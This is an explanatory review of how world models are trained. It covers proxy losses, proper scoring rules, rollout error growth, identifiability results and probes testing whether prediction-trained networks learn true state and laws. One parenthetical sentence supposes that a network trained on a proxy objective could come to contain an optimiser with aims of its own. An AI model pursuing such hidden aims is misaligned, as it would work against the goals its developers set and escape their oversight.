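# Training objectives for world models: what prediction losses and task scores stand in for, and whether a model can be trained for accuracy directly

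## What is a world model, and what would it mean to train for one?

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned representation of an environment's state and of how that state changes, usually in response to actions. A robot with a good world model can try a grasp in simulation before it moves its arm. A game-playing program can practise inside one, and if the model also renders its predictions as images, a person can explore it. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea from Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world in their minds, to Richard Sutton's 1990 Dyna architecture, which joined real experience, model learning, planning and acting in a single loop.

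Researchers now build world models by training neural networks to improve a number, such as error on the next video frame or reward on a task. None of the numbers in standard use measures the accuracy of the world model itself, but researchers hope that improving them will also produce an accurate model. How far this hope is justified, and whether a model can be trained for accuracy directly, are open questions.

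The Shanghai team describes two goals among researchers who build world models. Some want a model for understanding, with a compact internal state that exposes the objects and mechanisms at work, and use prediction mainly as a training signal. Others want a model for prediction and judge it by how well it simulates future states. The team puts understanding first, arguing that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still be useless for control if it loses track of hidden state or of what causes what.

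### States, actions and latents

A room has a window, a lamp and a wall switch. A camera films the window and the lamp, an operator works the switch, and a log records the frames and switch settings. The *state* is everything about the room now that affects its future, including the daylight, the switch position, the wiring and whether the bulb still works. An *observation* is what the learner sees of the state, here a single frame, which doesn't show the wiring. An *action* is whatever the operator does to the switch. The *transition kernel*, written $P^*(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ when the current state is $s$ and the action is $a$. If the bulb works and the operator turns the switch on, the kernel assigns almost all the probability to the lamp being lit and a small probability to the bulb blowing.

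Because the state is partly hidden, a learner that wants to act well has to keep a belief: a probability for each state the room might be in. The rule for updating it is

$$b_t(s_t) \propto O(o_t \mid s_t) \sum_{s_{t-1}} P^*(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\, b_{t-1}(s_{t-1}),$$

where $O(o_t \mid s_t)$ is the chance of seeing frame $o_t$ in state $s_t$. In words: run every old possibility forward through the kernel, then weight each result by how well it explains the new frame. If the switch is on and the frame shows an unlit lamp, most of the belief moves to "dead bulb". A learner needs some version of $P^*$ and $O$ to do this, and a world model is an attempt to supply them.

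A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. The *loss* is a single score for how badly the function does on the training data, and training adjusts the numbers step by step to lower it. An *optimum* is any setting of the numbers with the lowest possible loss, and there may be many.

World models for images often have three parts. An *encoder* turns each frame into a *latent*, a list of numbers that encodes the frame. A dynamics network predicts the next latent from earlier latents and actions. A *decoder* turns latents back into frames. The dynamics network's *one-step error* is its error when it receives the true past at every step. To predict several steps ahead, the model must take its own predictions as input because the true frames aren't available yet. This simulation is called a *rollout*, and early mistakes in it contribute to later ones.

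*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (Scardecchia and Yang, 2026) combines most of these parts in one toy experiment. Each observation is a list of 102 numbers. Two of them form a signal that moves by exactly the chosen action at each step, and the other hundred are random noise, redrawn at each step. Scardecchia and Yang trained an encoder to produce latents of 100 numbers, froze it, and then trained three models on its latents: a dynamics network to predict the next latent, a decoder to reconstruct the observation, and a *probe*, which is a small model trained to predict a chosen quantity (here the signal) from a network's internal activity.

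When the loss rewarded only reconstruction, the encoder gave the two signal coordinates no more weight than the other 100, which varied just as much, and its latents were no easier to predict than the raw observation. When the loss rewarded only distinguishing the true next latent from false ones, the errors on the signal and on the next latent fell by two orders of magnitude, but the decoder could recover very little of the observation. Mixing the two losses gave nearly full reconstruction, with a next-latent error almost 50 times lower than with reconstruction alone. The environment was the same in all three cases, so the differences in what the latent held came from the loss.

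### Three ways to be accurate

Suppose the room's operator switches the lamp on every day at dusk and off at dawn, and touches it at no other time. This habit is the *behaviour policy*, the rule used to choose the actions in the training data. A predictor that learns "dark means lit" forecasts the log perfectly but is wrong about what the switch does.

Three other rules fit the log just as well. The lamp could depend on the switch, the darkness, both together or either one. These four rules give different predictions only in situations that never occurred.

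| Rule for a lit lamp | Night, switch on (logged) | Day, switch off (logged) | Night, switch off (never tried) | Day, switch on (never tried) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch is on | lit | unlit | unlit | lit |
| Dark outside | lit | unlit | lit | unlit |
| Both | lit | unlit | unlit | unlit |
| Either | lit | unlit | lit | lit |

*Predictive accuracy* means getting future observations right, and all four rules do this perfectly as long as the operator keeps to the routine. *Interventional accuracy* means getting the effects of untried actions right, which only the first rule does. *Structural accuracy* means getting the underlying state and laws right, which here means that a circuit connects the switch to the bulb and that daylight is not part of that mechanism.

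The last two are different, though easy to confuse. A lookup table with the correct entry for each of the four situations would correctly answer every question about flipping the switch, without representing a bulb or circuit. But if someone unscrewed the bulb, the table would be wrong. Interventional accuracy is therefore always relative to a list of actions, and a model can have it for a short list without much structure. A model can also get half the structure. Its latent might hold the daylight, the lamp and the switch in separate places, each readable by a probe, while its dynamics still have darkness causing the light.

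A model with the whole state, the right observation rule and the right kernel for every state and action would be accurate in all three senses. But a model that is accurate in those senses doesn't necessarily have all of these parts. This matters because predictive accuracy on logged data is by far the easiest to measure.

### What training asks for instead

If the aim is an accurate kernel, there is an obvious quantity to minimise: the distance between the true $P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)$ and the model's $\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)$, averaged over states and actions. In one special case an ordinary prediction loss does measure it. When the learner sees the full state, the average surprise at the next state satisfies

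$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^*(\cdot \mid s,a)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions agree, and the constant is the randomness of the world, which no model can reduce. A lower loss here therefore means a better kernel. But the average covers only the state-action pairs in the data, which do not include "night, switch off". Outside toy problems, the learner also almost never receives the full state. It receives frames or words, and the loss measures how well it predicts those.

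Nobody, then, has a general way to tell a training process "improve this world model". What people can specify is a *proxy objective*, a quantity that training optimises in place of the one wanted: the second part of a video given the first, the answer to a question, a high score in a game. (A further worry is that a network trained on a proxy could come to contain an optimiser with aims of its own.)

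The proxies differ a lot across the systems that people call world models in late 2026. Video simulators are the most visible. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* page describes a model that generates worlds with sound, which users can explore and alter by typing. The page lists drift in visual details and object permanence over longer simulations as a limit. It puts continuous interaction at a few minutes, while Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026), which reported the opening to subscribers on 18 November, puts it at about one minute. Rivals include GWM Worlds 2 from the video company Runway, the Cosmos 3 models from the chipmaker NVIDIA, and World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), which generates "what comes next" from a shared context of text, images, video and 3D.

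Google DeepMind's page gives no training loss for Genie 4, but Scardecchia and Yang describe the common recipe for video world models. Engineers first train an encoder and decoder to reproduce frames, scoring the results on both raw pixels and perceived similarity. They then freeze the encoder and train a second network to predict its outputs, called latents. This network either chooses the next discrete visual token or, increasingly, uses diffusion, which means it learns to remove noise from corrupted future latents. Dreamer 4 also trains its encoder separately before freezing it. It belongs to a family of agents that learn to act by practicing in rollouts from their own world models, so its world model is partly a video simulator and partly a training environment.

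A *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, predicts the latent of a later or related view. Its loss is the distance between the predicted latent and the actual one, rather than between frames. An encoder can minimise this loss by mapping every input to the same point, which makes the next latent perfectly predictable. This is the extreme form of *collapse*, in which an encoder makes latents easy to predict by discarding information, and every JEPA needs some guard against it. According to TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026), Meta's V-JEPA 2-AC, which controls robot arms, learned from over a million hours of video and then about 62 hours of robot data. It completed 65 to 80 per cent of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects and settings, though in controlled laboratories. H-JEPA, a successor line that appeared on 5 October 2026, stacks several such predictors,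 and the higher ones predict further ahead and set subgoals for the lower ones. *LeWorldModel* (2026), another recent JEPA, trains from raw pixels.

Value-based planners learn to predict rewards and values (the total reward to expect from a state on). The appropriate standard for them is *value equivalence*, which two models meet if they give the same expected values for a chosen set of policies and value functions. It is less clear that language models count as world models. The Shanghai team would reserve the term for systems that keep an internal representation of state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. It takes experiments to determine whether a text predictor keeps such a representation.

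| Family | Examples | What training reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Video simulators | Genie 4, GWM Worlds 2, Cosmos 3, Atlas | In the common recipe: error in rebuilding frames, then error in predicting or denoising future latents |
| Latent-imagination agents | Dreamer 4 | Error in rebuilding frames and in predicting latents; the agent then trains for reward inside rollouts |
| JEPA planners | V-JEPA 2-AC, H-JEPA, LeWorldModel | Distance between predicted and actual latents, with a guard against collapse |
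| Value-based planners | MuZero, TD-MPC2 | Error in predicted rewards and values; for TD-MPC2, also in predicted latents |
| Language models | Gemini 4 | Surprise at the next word fragment; later training adds reward for good answers |

The true state and the true kernel appear nowhere in the right-hand column.

### A test for an objective

A loss that doesn't include the true state can still require a network to learn it. A fair test of whether an objective targets the model itself is whether every optimum is an accurate model, by a stated definition of accuracy and under stated conditions.

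The word "every" matters because a loss can have both correct and incorrect models among its optima. A correct model of the room is an optimum of the prediction loss on the operator's log, but so are the three wrong ones. The loss therefore targets predictive accuracy under the operator's routine, but fails the test for interventional accuracy. If the operator had sometimes forgotten to light the lamp at night and sometimes lit it at noon, only the correct rule would have been an optimum of the same loss. A claim about what a loss targets therefore has to state the conditions.

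Some objectives do pass. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, study a world with $N$ hidden variables $z$, independent of one another and each following a bell curve. An unknown process turns them into observations. From one view to the next, each variable keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value and picks up fresh noise. LeJEPA, a recent variant of JEPA, trains an encoder to place the two views close together while a second term keeps the latents in a standard bell-curve distribution, which rules out collapse. Write $h(z)$ for the latent that the encoder ends up assigning to hidden state $z$. The objective is to minimise

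$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|h(z') - h(z)\|^2\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(z) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I_N).$$

They prove that this loss cannot fall below $2(1-\rho)N$, and that it reaches that floor only if $h(z) = Qz$, where $Q$ is a rotation or reflection. Although $z$ does not appear in the objective, every optimum recovers it up to a rotation or reflection that no data could resolve. An objective has *identifiability* if every optimum recovers the true state or dynamics, up to harmless changes.

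The result is structural and holds only under strict conditions. The hidden variables must have that distribution, the latent must have exactly as many dimensions as the world, and the constraint must hold exactly, though real training satisfies it only approximately. The theorem also leaves out actions. The second view follows from the first through drift and noise, so the theorem alone guarantees nothing about the effect of an action such as flipping a switch. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning in the recovered latents is as good as planning in the true ones when rotation leaves the cost function unchanged, but their proof takes the effects of actions as given.

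The test concerns what an objective guarantees, which can differ from what a trained network does. Training may stop short of any optimum. It may also produce the right model even though the objective would have allowed a wrong one, because every learner has an *inductive bias*, a tendency to favor some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. A learner already inclined to think that switches work lamps would pick the first of the four rules, which fits everything in the log.

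## What does a perfect next-step predictor know, and what can it still get wrong?

Inductive bias and unfinished training make it hard to isolate the effect of a loss, so this section starts with a predictor that has had unlimited data and achieves the lowest loss possible for any function of its inputs. The loss determines what this predictor gets right, which differs considerably between the two most common losses.

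### Log loss and squared error

Under log loss, the predictor gives a probability to every possible outcome, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7. A forecaster who always says 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61. One who always says 0.9 has an average loss of 0.76, because the dry days are so costly. The honest forecast is always the best one. If outcome $y$ has true probability $q(y)$ and forecast probability $p(y)$, the average loss is a constant plus the divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$. Only the divergence depends on the forecast, and it is never negative. Since $\log x \le x-1$,

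$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_y q(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \le \sum_y q(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}-1\right) \le 0,$$

with equality only when $p = q$. The true distribution is therefore the only optimum.

Statisticians call a loss with this property a *strictly proper scoring rule*. The idea comes from meteorology, where Brier looked in 1950 for a score that forecasters couldn't improve by misreporting their beliefs. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) covers the case that matters for world models, in which the forecast depends on an input such as the frames so far. In this case, a loss is strictly proper exactly when its only optimum is the true conditional distribution for every input, apart from inputs that have probability zero in the data.

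Squared error works on a single guess $c$ instead of a distribution. Its average also splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}(Y-c)^2 = \operatorname{Var}(Y) + (\mathbb{E}Y - c)^2.$$

Under squared error, the best guess is the mean of the possible outcomes, regardless of the rest of the distribution. If a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right, the best guess leaves it on the ridge, where it never stays. In video, the same averaging happens at each pixel and produces blur. Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015) looked for other losses for this reason in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*.

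Under other error measures, the best forecast is a different feature of the distribution. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that for absolute error it is the median, and illustrates the effect by simulating a volatile asset price. One forecaster knows the process that generates the price and reports the true mean each day, while a pessimist always reports 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the pessimist has the lower absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, although the informed forecaster has a much lower squared error.

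It would be a mistake to conclude that every network trained with squared error learns only an average future. Diffusion models also train with squared error, but their task is to recover a clean sample $x$ from a noisy copy $\tilde x$. The best guess is again a mean, and by a result called Tweedie's formula, which *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) derives, that mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid \tilde x] = \tilde x + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(\tilde x),$$

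where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $p_\sigma$ is the distribution of noisy samples. So the network's output reveals the slope of the log-probability at that noise level. Slopes at all noise levels are enough to draw samples from the original distribution. A perfect diffusion model therefore has the whole distribution of the next frame, while a perfect JEPA that regresses the next latent with squared error has only its mean.

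### From one step to whole sequences

A world model has to run for many steps, and training usually scores one step at a time. Under log loss this turns out not to matter at the optimum. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given everything before it. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the true probability $P$ and the model's probability $Q$, and the product becomes a sum. Averaging over true sequences gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

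$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x_{1:T})\,\|\,Q(x_{1:T})\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

If every next-step distribution is exact, every term on the right is zero, and the model's distribution over whole sequences is exact too. Cao and Vempala (2025) make the same point for text in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. They write that, leaving computation aside, maximising the likelihood of the next token (a word fragment) is the same problem as maximising the likelihood of the whole document.

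If the goal is to learn the distribution of the observed sequences, then, next-step log loss is not a proxy, because its expected value equals the KL divergence from that distribution to the model's, plus a constant. This also applies to rollouts, where the model samples each step and feeds the sample back in. The resulting sequences are draws from $Q(x_{1:T})$, which at the optimum is the true distribution, even though the model never received its own output during training.

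Such a predictor also has to track the hidden state to the extent that it affects later observations. If two histories lead to different distributions of futures, the predictor's forecasts after them must differ at some step. Histories with the same distribution of futures form groups called *causal states*, and a perfect predictor must distinguish at least these groups. In the room with the lamp, an hour of frames with the switch on and the lamp dark belongs in a different group from an hour with the switch off, because the two lead to different forecasts for the next flip.

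When the predictor is imperfect, its errors add up along the sequence. A divergence of 0.01 per step comes to 10 over 1,000 steps. A typical sequence from the true distribution is then about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as probable under that distribution as under the model. *VeriCache* (2026), a paper on faster language-model inference, uses this exponential growth to explain why small per-token errors matter in long outputs.

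The damage is smaller over short stretches. Cao and Vempala consider any yes-or-no test of the next $k$ tokens, such as whether a line of arithmetic is correct. They run the test on the model's continuation of a true prefix and on the real continuation. If the average divergence per token is $\varepsilon$, the two pass rates, averaged over positions, differ by at most $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$, however long the document is. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and eight tokens, this bound is 0.2.

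How fast errors grow also depends on whether the true law is among the models that training can choose from. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show that when it is, more training sequences bring the generated sequences closer to the real ones at a rate that doesn't depend on sequence length. When it isn't, training with log loss can select a poor model. In their example, some available model is a small distance from the truth, measured over whole sequences, but the model with the best next-token loss has a squared distance that grows in proportion to sequence length until it nears its maximum. They prove that no loss that adds up scores token by token can avoid this kind of growth in general.

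### Why the error of a perfect model still grows

Rollout error grows even when the model makes no mistakes. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives the usual explanation for bad long simulations, which is that early mistakes cause later ones. That explanation is often right for imperfect models.

Wang, Cai and Hong (2026), in *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, show this with processes simple enough to solve by hand. Their first is an autoregression, a number that keeps nine tenths of its value at each step and receives fresh noise with variance 1:

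$$x_{t+1} = 0.9\,x_t + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

They fitted the coefficient by minimizing one-step squared error and got 0.9001, which is essentially exact. The one-step error was 0.998, almost all of it due to noise. They then rolled the fitted rule forward without noise, multiplying by the coefficient at each step, and after sixteen steps the squared error was 5.10.

Writing out the recurrence shows where the increase comes from. For a coefficient $a$ and a horizon of $K$ steps,

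$$x_{t+K} = a^K x_t + \sum_{j=0}^{K-1} a^j \varepsilon_{t+K-j}.$$

The forecast is the first term. The error is everything in the sum, namely noise that hadn't yet occurred when the forecast began. The noise terms are independent, so their variances add to

$$R_K = \sigma^2\,\frac{1-a^{2K}}{1-a^2},$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. With the variance measured in the sample, this gives 5.07 at sixteen steps.

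| Coefficient | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted on one step (0.9001) | 0.998 | 1.813 | 3.007 | 4.298 | 5.100 |
| Fitted on eight-step rollouts (0.8930) | 0.998 | 1.813 | 3.009 | 4.300 | 5.101 |
| True coefficient (0.9) | 0.998 | 1.813 | 3.007 | 4.298 | 5.100 |
| Formula | 0.998 | 1.807 | 2.992 | 4.280 | 5.073 |

Forecasts made with the true coefficient also have an error of 5.100, so the fivefold increase is uncertainty that no better model could have removed. Training on eight-step rollouts didn't lower the error. Rollout training can help when the one-step model is flawed. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), it reduced a learned robot simulator's long-horizon error. By sixteen steps, very little can be predicted. The forecast has shrunk to about a fifth of the current value, and its error is 97 per cent of the error from always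 guessing zero.

Two common ways of reporting error would mislead here. The first is to report only the one-step error, which is 0.998 at every point, however long the sequence, and does not measure the spread of a sixteen-step simulation.

The second is to judge a simulator by the squared error of its rollouts. This measure favours the noiseless rollout, even though that rollout decays smoothly towards zero, which the real process never does. A proper simulator would add fresh noise at each step, and its runs would have exactly the right distribution. But its squared error would be about 10, twice that of the noiseless rollout, because the simulated noise and the real noise are independent and both add to the error.

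We can compute the lowest achievable error for the autoregression, but nobody knows it for a robot or a video, so we can't tell from a rising rollout error curve alone how much of the error a better model would remove.

The noiseless rollout in this example is at least a correct forecast of the mean. That depends on the rule being linear. Wang and colleagues' second process squares the current value and adds noise with mean 0 and variance 1:

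$$z_{t+1} = z_t^2 + \varepsilon_{t+1}.$$

The perfect one-step predictor under squared error is $f(z) = z^2$. Applying it twice from 0 gives a forecast of 0. In the real process, the first step lands on $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and the second step squares it, so the true mean two steps ahead is $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_{t+1}^2] = 1$. The rollout is wrong at the second step, even though the one-step predictor is exactly right, because it squares the mean of the first step instead of averaging the squares of its possible values.

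Adding noise with variance 1 at each step is enough to correct the two-step forecast, but not the three-step forecast. The true mean at the third step is $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^4] + 1$, which depends on the shape of the noise. It is 4 for bell-curve noise and 2 for noise that is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, although both have the same mean and variance. Minimizing one-step squared error gives the same predictor for both kinds of noise, whereas minimizing log loss gives different predictors because its optimum includes the shape of the noise.

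### When the input leaves out part of the state

The chain rule requires each prediction to use the full history, but many models have access to less than that. Wang and colleagues' third process shows the problem this causes.

A point moves around a circle by 0.4 radians per step, and the learner receives only its horizontal position. For almost any horizontal position, the point could be on either the upper or lower half of the circle. These two possibilities lead to different next positions, so no function of the current value predicts the next one. Two successive values are enough to predict every later value, because they show which way the point is moving.

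The experiment added a little noise to the motion and the observations. One network received only the current value. Others received the last eight values and were trained with either a one-step loss or a loss on eight-step rollouts.

| Input and loss | 1 step ahead | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current value, one-step loss | 0.165 | 0.572 | 1.670 | 2.268 | 0.778 |
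| Last eight values, one-step loss | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.024 | 0.030 | 0.056 |
| Last eight values, eight-step loss | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.021 | 0.027 | 0.053 |

At sixteen steps, the window cuts the error from 0.778 to 0.056. This understates the difference, because a full turn takes 15.7 steps. The point is almost back where it started, so a forecast that stays near the current value looks better than it should. The error at eight steps is more informative. If both hidden positions are equally likely, the best one-step guess is 0.92 times the current value, and multiplying by 0.92 eight times gives about half the current value. By then the point has gone halfway round, so the true value is roughly the current one with its sign reversed.

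The network that receives only the current value may be a perfect predictor given its input, but it lacks information that a longer training horizon wouldn't supply. With the eight values available, the one-step loss did about as well as the eight-step loss. An isotropy penalty, which LeJEPA uses to prevent collapse, wouldn't supply the missing information either. Wang and colleagues prove that for a fixed encoder such a penalty has no effect on the learned transition. A video model with limited memory can also lack information when something it needs is no longer in the frames it holds.

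These tests check algebra on synthetic data, using tiny networks and at most three random seeds. They don't measure how large each effect is in a real simulator. The effects don't depend on scale, though, because a larger network with the same input and loss would have the same optimum.

### What remains open at the optimum

A predictor that is trained with log loss, sees the full history and gives exact next-step distributions still isn't guaranteed to be right about histories that never occur in the data. This is the exception in Waghmare and Ziegel's theorem, and it is why we can't tell from the lamp's log what the switch does.

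The predictor may also need to track much less than a full model of the environment would. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the environment contains a hidden bit and each observation is a noisy reading of it. One action resets the bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the other, a hold, leaves it unchanged. An agent can hold for any number of steps and get a new reading at each one, so a full model of the environment needs infinitely many belief states. If the controller that produced the data always resets the bit after one or two holds, however, only finitely many beliefs arise, and a perfect predictor of that data needs only those. Training then doesn't determine what it would predict after ten holds in a row.

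A predictor can be wrong about the result of an action even when that action is common in the data. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes an expert who is told which of two boxes holds a prize and always opens that one. A perfect predictor of this expert's record assigns probability 1 to a prize whichever box the expert opens. If the predictor chooses the box without the expert's information, it still assigns probability 1 to a prize, although the actual chance is one half.

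Networks that reach the optimum can also differ in how they represent what they have learned. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study networks that turn an input into a list of numbers and compare it with another list for each possible output, as language models do. They build on an earlier theorem that if two such networks give exactly the same predictions for every input, their internal lists are the same up to an invertible linear map, provided that the lists vary in enough directions. This is a loose form of identifiability, because a linear map can stretch the internal space and mix its axes, so no single axis has to stand for the lamp or the daylight.

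The theorem also concerns only the list from which the network reads its prediction, not how the network computes it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that nothing built into transformers, the usual architecture for language models, pushes them to compress the past into a compact state with a consistent update rule, because they can access the whole history at every step. A perfect predictor could therefore make the same forecasts as one that kept a belief about the room, without storing that belief in any one place.

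### Just short of the optimum

No real network reaches the optimum, and sometimes none could. A perfect predictor of text would have to complete the sentence "The prime factors of 49990139543 are ...", and others like it with much larger numbers. Someone can write such a sentence easily by picking the primes first and multiplying them, but predicting it from left to right requires factoring the number. Cao and Vempala show that if factoring is as hard as cryptographers have long assumed, a predictor of limited size must fail once the numbers are large enough.

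Their main theorem is more encouraging. If training finds the lowest next-token loss for networks of a given size, and a slightly larger network would barely improve on it, then no small network that examines $k$ tokens at a time can reliably tell the model's text from real text. If one could, it could be used to improve the model, because making the continuations that fail its test less likely would lower the loss and require only a slightly larger model. The required model size grows only polynomially with $k$ and doesn't depend on the length of the document. However, the bound on running time grows exponentially with $k$, and the theorem assumes that training finds the best network of each size, which nobody can guarantee in practice.

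A model can pass every short test without any information about the state. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. Two players drop disks into seven columns, each 1,000 disks high, until the board is full. The state is the number of disks in each column, and the only rule is that nobody may play in a full column. Vafa and colleagues prove that for worlds like this, with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model that allows exactly the legal next moves after every sequence has recovered all the rules. But a model with no information about the board, which always gives each column a probability of one seventh, proposes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states. If the players choose at random among the open columns, its probabilities are exactly right until the first column fills up.

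The guarantee about internal representations is just as fragile. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of networks whose predictions become arbitrarily similar while their internal representations stay fixed and far from any linear match. They do this by making both networks increasingly confident. The two networks agree on the most likely answer and differ only in how they rank the unlikely ones, which stop affecting the loss as confidence rises. Similarly, in practice, image classifiers that Nielsen and colleagues trained on the same data reached similar accuracy with quite different representations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks learned more similar representations, which suggests that inductive bias helps determine the representation where the loss does not.

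## Do networks trained on prediction learn the laws behind the data?

Since accurate predictions alone don't reveal what a network has learned, researchers train networks on data whose laws they already know. Planetary orbits are a convenient choice, because two good accounts of them exist. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force between the two bodies,

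$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant. Both accounts predict where a planet will be next month. Newton's also covers falling apples and rockets that fire their engines.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of tokens. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens to predict the next token, using log loss. On new solar systems, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. When it predicted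 a hundred steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the squared error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

To test whether the network had learned Newton's law, they fine-tuned it, continuing its training on a small set of new examples that gave the force on each planet at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our solar system. The network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly.

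In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned the network on the size of the force in 9,000 two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 others. The force depends on the planet's mass, which can hardly be inferred from its orbit, so they added two known forces from each test orbit to the training data. That left distance as the only thing varying within an orbit. They then ran symbolic regression, a search over short formulas, on the network's predicted forces for five samples, each standing for a different galaxy, and got five different formulas. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five didn't contain the distance.

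Symbolic regression returns its best formula even when the predictions follow none, so these formulas shouldn't be read as laws that the network had adopted. The important result is that the predictions didn't follow Newton's law, although a learner with the right state could have found it. Vafa and colleagues checked this with a very simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, and estimated each force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression on these estimates recovered Newton's law for all five samples.

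### The inductive bias probe

The force experiment tests one function of the state. Vafa and colleagues also built a more general test, the *inductive bias probe*. Any learner that has only a few examples must extrapolate, and the way it does so shows its inductive bias. If training on prediction has given a network the right notion of state, then the network should extrapolate by state on new tasks too. For a world with finitely many states, the test works like this:

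1. Give every state a random label, 0 or 1.
2. Take 100 sequences, label each according to the state it ends in, and fine-tune a copy of the network on them.
3. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. Take pairs of sequences and count how often the copies give both members the same label.

Two sequences that end in the same state always have the same label, so the copies' predictions for them should agree. Vafa and colleagues call this *respecting state*. Two sequences that end in different states have the same label only half the time, so predictions for them should agree no more often than that, which is *distinguishing state*. If $\hat m_D(x)$ is the prediction for sequence $x$ after fine-tuning on dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ is the state in which $x$ ends, the two scores are

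$$\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\big] \quad\text{and}\quad 1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big],$$

rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are necessary. A network that gives every sequence the same label respects state perfectly and distinguishes nothing.

The planetary test, where the state is continuous, used random linear functions of the state as labels and compared the orbit network with a learner that had the true state. The network did badly, often making similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

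The other two test worlds are simpler. In the lattice, a walker on a line of five positions steps left, steps right or stays put, and can't step off either end. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flipping each other's discs. Each game is a list of the squares played, and the state is the arrangement of discs on the board. Five kinds of network learned to predict the next move in each world. Their top prediction was always legal in the lattice and legal more than 99 per cent of the time in Othello.

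| Network | Lattice: respects state | Lattice: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.574 | 0.803 | 0.632 | 0.797 |
| LSTM | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |
| Transformer | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.571 | 0.866 | 0.682 | 0.728 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.617 | 0.864 | 0.653 | 0.694 |

The transformer has the lowest scores on the lattice, a world with only five states. The other four architectures carry a running summary from one step to the next, which may help them track position. In Othello, learning to predict moves didn't improve the transformer's score for respecting the board, which was 0.703, compared with 0.708 for a transformer that started from random weights. Its score for distinguishing boards was lower, at 0.624 compared with 0.843.

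Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and the loss at that step doesn't reward telling them apart. If the difference matters later in the game, a transformer can go back over all the moves played so far. Consistent with this explanation, the transformer's score for distinguishing boards was 0.625 when the legal moves differed and 0.458 when they were the same, and the other four networks also scored higher when the legal moves differed. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a Mamba network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board with the right set of legal moves.

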